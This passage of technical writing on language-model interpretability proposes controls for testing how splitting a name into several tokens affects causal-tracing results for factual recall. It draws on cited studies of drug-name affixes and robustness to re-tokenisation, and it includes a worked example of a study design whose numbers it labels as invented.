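The most direct experiment is to trace the same name twice, once as a single token and once split into several tokens, so that only the split changes. This isn't enough on its own, because artificial splits are unusual inputs and names that tokenisers normally split have no whole version for comparison. No published study appears to trace the same facts with both whole and split names, so nobody knows how much splitting raises or lowers recovery. Most of the controls below are therefore proposals, supported by experiments on related questions.

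### What each control predicts

The controls have to distinguish two explanations of the peak at the last subject token. The first is name assembly, in which the MLPs there only help to build the name, and the second is content storage, in which they also recall the fact. Both can produce the same recovery curve for a split name, so it is more useful to measure how much recovery falls when researchers freeze the MLPs at that position in their corrupted form, as Meng and colleagues did. The table calls this fall the MLP effect.

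| Control | Stays fixed | Varies | Name assembly predicts | Content storage predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, whole and artificially split | Name, sentence, fact | Number of pieces | Large MLP effect only in the split version | Large MLP effect in both versions |
| Different names matched on frequency | Approximate familiarity | Number of pieces, and the name itself | MLP effect grows with the number of pieces | MLP effect about as large for one-token names |
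| Real and invented names, with the fact stated in the prompt | Number of pieces, last piece, sentence | Whether training could have taught the model the fact | Similar MLP effect for both | Smaller MLP effect for invented names |
| Same name, different question | Name, split, clean states at the name | Fact | Recovery rises at the same layers for every question | Recovery may rise at different layers |
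| Different names with the same last piece | Last piece, number of pieces | Earlier pieces | MLP effect ends soon after the last position can identify the name | MLP effect continues well beyond that layer |
| Real and invented stems crossed with real and invented endings | Number of pieces | Which parts are real | Complete real names have a larger effect than real endings alone | The same |
| Regression across names | Frequency and clean probability, by statistical adjustment | Number of pieces | Number of pieces predicts the MLP effect | Number of pieces adds little |

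Freezing has the side effect of pushing the model towards another subject. This happens with both the whole and split versions of a name, so comparing them removes much of the side effect. Suppose that freezing lowers recovery by 0.40 in the split version and by 0.30 in the whole one (invented values). Joining the pieces then accounts for about 0.10. The remaining 0.30 comes from recall, the side effect, or other processing that single tokens also need. If freezing lowered recovery by only 0.05 in the whole version, joining the pieces would account for most of the drop in the split version.

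Changing the question while keeping the name fixed can help separate the two effects. "Osaka is in the country of" and "Osaka has an airport called" are identical up to the end of the name, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the clean states at the name are identical too. If recovery rises at layer 6 for the country and at layer 12 for the airport, assembly alone is a poor explanation, since the model assembles the name only once. But the model might need only a rough representation of the name to identify the country, as "Madame" may have been enough to suggest France. If both curves rise together, both explanations remain possible, because MLPs could retrieve several facts in the same layers.

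Comparing names that end in the same piece can reveal when information about the rest of the name reaches the last position. Suppose the tokeniser splits "Osaka" into "Os" and "aka", and "Dhaka" into "Dh" and "aka". At layer 0, copying the state at "aka" from the Osaka prompt into the Dhaka prompt changes nothing, because the two states are the same. The first layer at which the copy changes the answer from "Bangladesh" to "Japan" is the first at which the state contains enough to identify Osaka, so facts specific to Osaka can't be there any earlier. The model may go on combining the pieces for several more layers, so this layer is only a lower bound on where the combining ends. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* applies the same idea to ordinary words, using pairs such as "poor" and "error".

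Invented names are the weakest of these controls. A prompt about an invented name has no correct answer unless the prompt supplies one, and then the model can copy the answer for real names too, which shrinks the difference between real and invented names. A small MLP effect for invented names is also ambiguous, because the model may fail to assemble a name it has never seen. Kaplan and colleagues could often tell real words from nonsense words by the state at the last piece.

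### How well models cope with artificial splits

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* warns against comparing a word's probability under two different splits, because the model saw only one of them in training. The same objection applies to recovery. If recovery differs between "Osaka" and "Os" + "aka", the cause may be the extra position or the unfamiliar combination of tokens.

Recent work suggests that models handle such input better than one might expect. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, re-split whole prompts in 20 benchmarks, either at random into smaller pieces or into single characters. With random splits, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Their WikidataQA benchmark is closest to the prompts of causal tracing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

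| Instruction-tuned model | Normal split | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6 | 66.2 | 60.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.2 | 44.4 | 41.0 |

A tracing study would split only one name in the prompt, so performance should drop less, as in Kaplan and colleagues' test with capital cities. The drop also depends on the language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the random splits in 27 languages and found average relative drops of about 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen 3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. Languages that the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces were more sensitive. A check on English names is therefore weak evidence about names in other languages.

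The models in these benchmarks were all instruction-tuned, meaning they had further training to answer requests. Causal tracing often uses base models, which lack this training. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models prompts split into single characters, the output was full of errors such as "haviin". The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat re-split words correctly 90.8% of the time, but it scored 48.2%, about chance, at telling a misspelt word from a correctly spelt word in an unusual split. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the word but mistakes the split for a spelling error, and that base models then imitate the error. The chance-level score could also mean that the model is bad at spotting misspellings in general.

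If their explanation is right, splitting can lower the clean probability of "Japan" because the model assigns more probability to another typing error, even though it still represents the split word as Osaka. That would change the total effect, and therefore recovery, without changing the model's stored information about Osaka. The difference between the logits of "Japan" and a wrong country should be less sensitive to this, because a more probable typing error lowers both logits.

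Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the normal tokens inside models that had received single characters. Their "word recovery" has nothing to do with recovery in causal tracing. It is the share of a prompt's normal tokens that appear among the five closest vocabulary entries to any state in a layer. The figures below are ranges over four question-answering benchmarks:

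| Model | Highest word recovery in any layer | Accuracy lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96%–97% | 3.5–7.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51%–55% | 2.3–9.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56%–71% | 30.8–35.8 points |

Another experiment subtracted from each state the component pointing towards the rebuilt word. Accuracy fell sharply when the subtraction began in early layers and hardly at all when it began late, so the models do use the rebuilt words. However, the readout identified fewer of Qwen's words than Llama's, yet Qwen lost far less accuracy. A researcher therefore can't conclude that one model has assembled a split name less well than another because its states resemble the whole word less.

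The model fails to reassemble some artificially split words, such as "advance" + "d". *Inside the LLM Word Factory* describes a linear probe that predicts from early-layer states whether the model will reassemble a word. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 in natural text. A tracing study could use the probe to report successful and failed splits separately. Dropping the failures would hide part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The probe could also be run on names that the tokeniser normally splits, but there would be no way to check its predictions for them.

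### Keeping frequency apart from splitting

Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing words that are single tokens. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) replaced nouns in existing test sentences with single-token nouns, for example "stone" for "pumpkin" in "The pumpkin near the child is". This works when any plausible noun will do. In a study of facts, replacing a name changes the fact, and using only single-token names limits the study to names common enough to have their own vocabulary entry.

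One-token and split names aren't directly comparable, mainly because a model has usually seen more text about the things that one-token names refer to. A weaker peak for split names may therefore mean that the model knows less about the things they name and guesses more. Such guesses are common even among correct answers. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts for which GPT-2 XL seemed to know the fact, using data on the subjects' popularity to help separate recall from guesses. They found that 510 of the predictions might come from heuristics, 175 of them at least partly from the look of a name, and estimated that only about 478 reflected exact recall. If the model guesses more often on split names, a comparison by number of pieces will partly reflect the difference between recall and guessing.

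The obvious way to separate the two effects is to match each one-token name with a split name that appears about as often in the training text, belongs to the same category and has a similar clean probability. Such pairs are scarce because the most common names are nearly all single tokens and the rarest are nearly all split. Most matches therefore come from a narrow range of frequencies around the cutoff for the tokeniser's vocabulary. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* compares strings on either side of this cutoff, and a tracing study could use the same method with recovery as the outcome.

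This method would be hard to apply to causal tracing. It requires a list of the strings that narrowly missed the vocabulary, which developers seldom publish, so the study had to train its own models. Its estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 strings and became stable with at least 1,000 on each side of the vocabulary cutoff. Few of those strings would be names, and a small model trained for such a study could correctly complete factual prompts about even fewer.

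A regression can use all the names instead of only the matched ones. For name i, at a given position and layer,

Recovery_i = β₀ + β₁ × k_i + β₂ × log f_i + β₃ × P_i + error

where k is the number of pieces, f is the name's frequency in the training text and P is the clean probability of the answer. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much recovery changes with each additional piece when the other two stay the same. The same model can be fitted to the MLP effect, for which the two explanations differ more clearly.

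No study seems to have run this regression on recovery, but Ghosh and Jyothi fitted a similar one to accuracy. They used logistic regression to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly with a random split, based on its result with the normal split and the number of tokens per word in the normal split. For English, the coefficients were 3.42 for the normal-split result and −1.11 for tokens per word. Since e^(−1.11) ≈ 0.33, one more token per word cuts the odds of a correct answer with the random split to about a third, given the same result with the normal split.

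The regression has two weaknesses when applied to recovery. First, recovery is divided by the total effect, which includes the clean probability P, and splitting may lower P. If it does, adjusting for P can remove some of the effect that β₁ should capture, so the researcher should report results with and without the adjustment. Second, k and log f overlap. If their correlation is r, the variance of the estimate of β₁ grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − r²), ignoring the third predictor. With r = −0.8, the factor is 1 / 0.36 ≈ 2.8, so the study needs almost three times as many names for the same precision.

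### Real and invented parts of drug names

The study closest to a test of splitting and meaning together concerns medicines. Drug names have standard endings that indicate a class. For example, "-cillin" in "ampicillin" marks a type of antibiotic. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested how far language models rely on these endings, which they call affixes, and how far on knowledge of the particular drug. They took 653 real drugs and crossed real and invented stems with real and invented affixes:

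| | Real affix | Invented affix |
|---|---|---|
| Real stem | RR: ampicillin | RN: real stem, invented affix |
| Invented stem | NR: dimicillin | NN: dimiglimto |

Each drug had ten sets of invented variants. In a multiple-choice task, the model had to define the drug by choosing among the correct class definition, two wrong definitions and "non-existent drug". In a second task, the model had to say whether the drug was effective for a condition, and the probability of "Yes" measured whether the model treated the name as a real medicine.

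Let p be the probability of the class definition, or of "Yes" in the second task. The total signal is p(RR) − p(NN), and three scores divide it up:

Affix score = [p(NR) − p(NN)] / [p(RR) − p(NN)]

Stem score = [p(RN) − p(NN)] / [p(RR) − p(NN)]

Whole-name score = [p(RR) − p(NR) − p(RN) + p(NN)] / [p(RR) − p(NN)]

The whole-name score, which the paper calls holistic, measures the part of the signal that appears only when the real stem and real affix occur together. The numerators add up to the total signal, so the scores add up to 1. For example, if the probabilities for RR, NR, RN and NN are 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 (invented values), the total signal is 0.70 and the scores are about 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. A score can exceed 1, as when OLMo 3 7B had an affix score of 2.27 for the real drug antazoline, whose properties it confused with those of naphazoline.

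Mo and colleagues averaged the scores over the ten variants and assigned each drug to its highest score if that led the next one by at least 0.1. They set aside drugs whose total signal was small or unstable:

| Model and task | Affix | Whole name | Stem | Mixed | No reliable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
| OLMo 3 7B, effectiveness | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
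| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, effectiveness | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 | 258 |

Mo and colleagues also counted how often each drug name appears in OLMo's training text, which is public. Whole-name scores rose with frequency in both tasks (rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.19), while affix scores fell with frequency in the multiple-choice task (−0.21). These correlations changed little after adjusting for the probability of the correct response to the real name. They are weak, but their direction fits the idea that models rely more on parts of a name when the whole name is less common in the training text.

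The activation-patching experiment used 168 sets covering 56 affixes. In each set, all four versions of the name had the same number of tokens, the full prompts also matched in token count, and the total signal was above 0.1. The experiment restored single states from NR or RN prompts in the NN prompt. In OLMo and Qwen, restoring states from NR, which has the real affix, had strong effects at the last subject token in roughly layers 2 to 10 and at the end of the prompt in later layers. Restoring states from RN, which has the real stem, had much weaker effects.

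They also patched Meditron3, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B with additional medical training, in the multiple-choice task only. The figures are rises in the probability of the correct option, so they are indirect effects and not recoveries:

| Position | Best layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First subject token | 1 | 0.004 |
| Middle subject tokens | 0 | 0.023 |
| Second-to-last subject token | 3 | 0.086 |
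| Last subject token | 4 | 0.176 |
| End of the prompt | 25 | 0.273 |

This resembles the usual peak at the last subject token, but a drug's affix is also the final piece or pieces of its name. When the clean and corrupted names differ in their affix, restoring the state at the end of the name should help even if the model never combines the affix with the stem, because that is where the text changed. The effect of 0.086 one position earlier may arise because many affixes cover more than one piece.

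The crossed design partly separates the effect of splitting from the effect of meaning. The names in each set have the same number of pieces, so that number can't explain why real affixes have a strong effect and real stems a weak one. Ending at the restored position isn't enough to explain the difference either, because the RN and NR names both end there. But the two halves of a drug name aren't equally informative. The stem dominated for only 11 of OLMo's 653 drugs in the multiple-choice task, so its effect may be weak only because it carries little information about the drug's class. The design can't separate the effect of the affix's meaning from that of its place at the end of the name.

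A better comparison is between RR and NR, which share the real affix. For drugs in the affix group, restoring states from either one had nearly the same effect in the early and middle layers. For drugs in the whole-name group, RR had a clearly larger effect, and the difference must depend on the stem. This difference shows that the model uses the combination of stem and affix, but the restored state could contain either an assembled name or facts the model has recalled about the drug.

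Mo and colleagues also compared pairs of invented names that share an affix. The model classified one name in each pair as a member of the drug class and the other as non-existent. They trained a method that exchanges a single component of the state at the name's last token, and in layers 7 to 10 of OLMo this reversed the model's top answer in up to 45% of cases. Since both names had the same affix, the exchanged component can't merely identify the affix. But the tokeniser may still have split the affix differently after each stem.

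They also tested whether affix scores depended on tokenisation. They measured how far the actual split was from a clean cut between stem and affix, and how many more tokens it had. Neither measure correlated significantly with the affix score in any of six combinations of model and task. They conclude that reliance on affixes isn't a tokenisation artefact. The check covers the models' answers but not the patching results, so it doesn't show that the peak at the last subject token is independent of the split.

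The length filter also limits how far the patching results apply. They cover only 56 of the original 653 affixes. Tokenisers usually cut invented strings into many pieces, so requiring equal length probably favours real drugs with heavily split names and removes familiar ones with few tokens. Names of equal length can also be split in different places. Of two four-piece names, one may have the affix in its last piece while the other has it spread over the last three.

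Repeating the experiment with names that have the class marker at the start, such as "cef-" in the antibiotic cefalexin, could separate the effect of the affix from the effect of being at the end of the name. If the effect began at the first piece and moved to the last in higher layers, the model would be carrying the information to the end of the name. If it stayed at the first piece, the peaks in the present results would mostly reflect the position of the affix.

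### A complete design for a factual-recall study

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much splitting changes the tracing peak for facts about cities. The base version of OLMo 3 7B is suitable because its training text is public, so the researcher can count how often each name occurs. The prompt is "According to the atlas, Osaka is a city in the country of". The opening words keep the name out of the unusual first position, and every city name has the same space before it. The answers are all countries with one-token names.

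The main sample consists of cities with one-token names, each presented whole, in two pieces and in three pieces. The researcher tries several cuts, such as "Os" + "aka" and "O" + "saka", and averages their results so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single unusual cut. A second sample contains cities whose names the tokeniser normally splits in three, chosen to cover the same range of frequencies as the main sample. A third contains cities with three-token names that aren't matched for frequency, to show the result of an uncontrolled comparison.

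Paired comparisons need far fewer names than comparisons between separate groups. If the difference in recovery between the whole and split versions of a name has a standard deviation of 0.20, 100 names give a standard error of 0.20 / √100 = 0.02. If recovery has a standard deviation of 0.30 in each of two separate groups, the same standard error requires 450 names per group, since √(2 × 0.30² / 450) = 0.02.

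The researcher corrupts each prompt by replacing the city with another city in the same form, whole or split. "Lyon" replaces "Osaka", and "Ly" + "on" replaces "Os" + "aka", so the corrupted prompt has the same meaning in both conditions. A second run that uses noise instead of a replacement city shows whether the result depends on the corruption method.

Before tracing, the researcher records the clean probability and the total effect for every version. The main analysis includes only cities for which the model answers correctly in every version, but the researcher also reports how many cities this excludes. If the model fails on 30 of 200 cities only after splitting, those failures are also an effect of splitting.

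The trace then restores whole states at each piece and each layer, with and without frozen MLPs, and then restores all pieces of the name together. To avoid selecting a layer whose effect is large by chance, the researcher chooses which layers to report using half of the cities and measures the effects in the other half. Swaps between cities that share a last piece show when the state at the last position can be used to identify the city. The test with a changed relation uses a second question about each city, such as what its main language is.

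The results might look like this. All values are invented, and recovery and the MLP effect refer to the last piece:

| Names | Pieces | Clean probability | Recovery, layer 1 | Recovery, layer 8 | MLP effect, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token names, whole | 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| The same names, split | 2 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| The same names, split | 3 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
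| Normally split, matched on frequency | 3 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Normally split, not matched | 3 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Without controls, one-token and three-piece names differ by 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 at layer 8. The difference falls to 0.10 when the names are matched on frequency, and it is 0.08 when the same names are compared whole and split. In this example, splitting would account for less than half of the original difference, and frequency for most of the rest. Artificial splits are unfamiliar to the model, while matched names may differ in other ways. Because the two controls have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. The MLP effect rises only from 0.30 to 0.38 when the same names go from one piece to three, so assembling the pieces would be a small part of the MLP effect, although the 0.30 could still include the side effect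 of freezing.

If artificially splitting the same names gave a difference of 0.02 and matching gave 0.15, the researcher couldn't tell whether the model handles normal splits worse than artificial ones or whether the matching had missed something, such as how much training text there is about each city. The regression can help separate these explanations because it can include more measures of familiarity.

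Results for names of different lengths need to stay separate in the final report, because pooling them can create relationships that don't appear within any single length. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, found such a case in two small Qwen models, which split numbers into digits. The experiment tested whether prompts about loving a certain animal made certain numbers more likely, and the reverse. With scores averaged per token and numbers of one to three digits pooled, the correlations were 0.097 and 0.233. They fell to −0.049 and −0.032 when the scores were standardised within each length, so the positive correlations had come entirely from differences between the lengths.

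The same can happen with recovery. For any two quantities X and Y measured on names with k pieces,

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | k)] + Cov(E[X | k], E[Y | k])

The first term is the average relationship between X and Y among names with the same number of pieces, and the second comes from differences in the number of pieces. If X is frequency and Y is recovery, frequent names could show higher recovery in the pooled data only because they have fewer pieces.

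Some ways of averaging make this harder to notice. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, patched models that count the letters in a word. They combined scores from prompts of different token lengths and weighted each score s by its absolute size:

Weighted mean = Σ |s| × s / Σ |s|

The weighted mean, which weights each score by its own size, is meant to keep many small scores from hiding a strong one. If one name has a score of 0.60 and three others have 0.05 each (invented values), the ordinary mean is 0.19 and the weighted mean is 0.49. But if the first name is a single token and the others are split, the weighted mean mainly describes the single-token name. A table of scores by number of tokens shows the difference directly, provided it also gives the number of names in each row and an uncertainty range calculated by resampling names, because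 several prompts about the same city aren't independent evidence about how splitting affects recovery.
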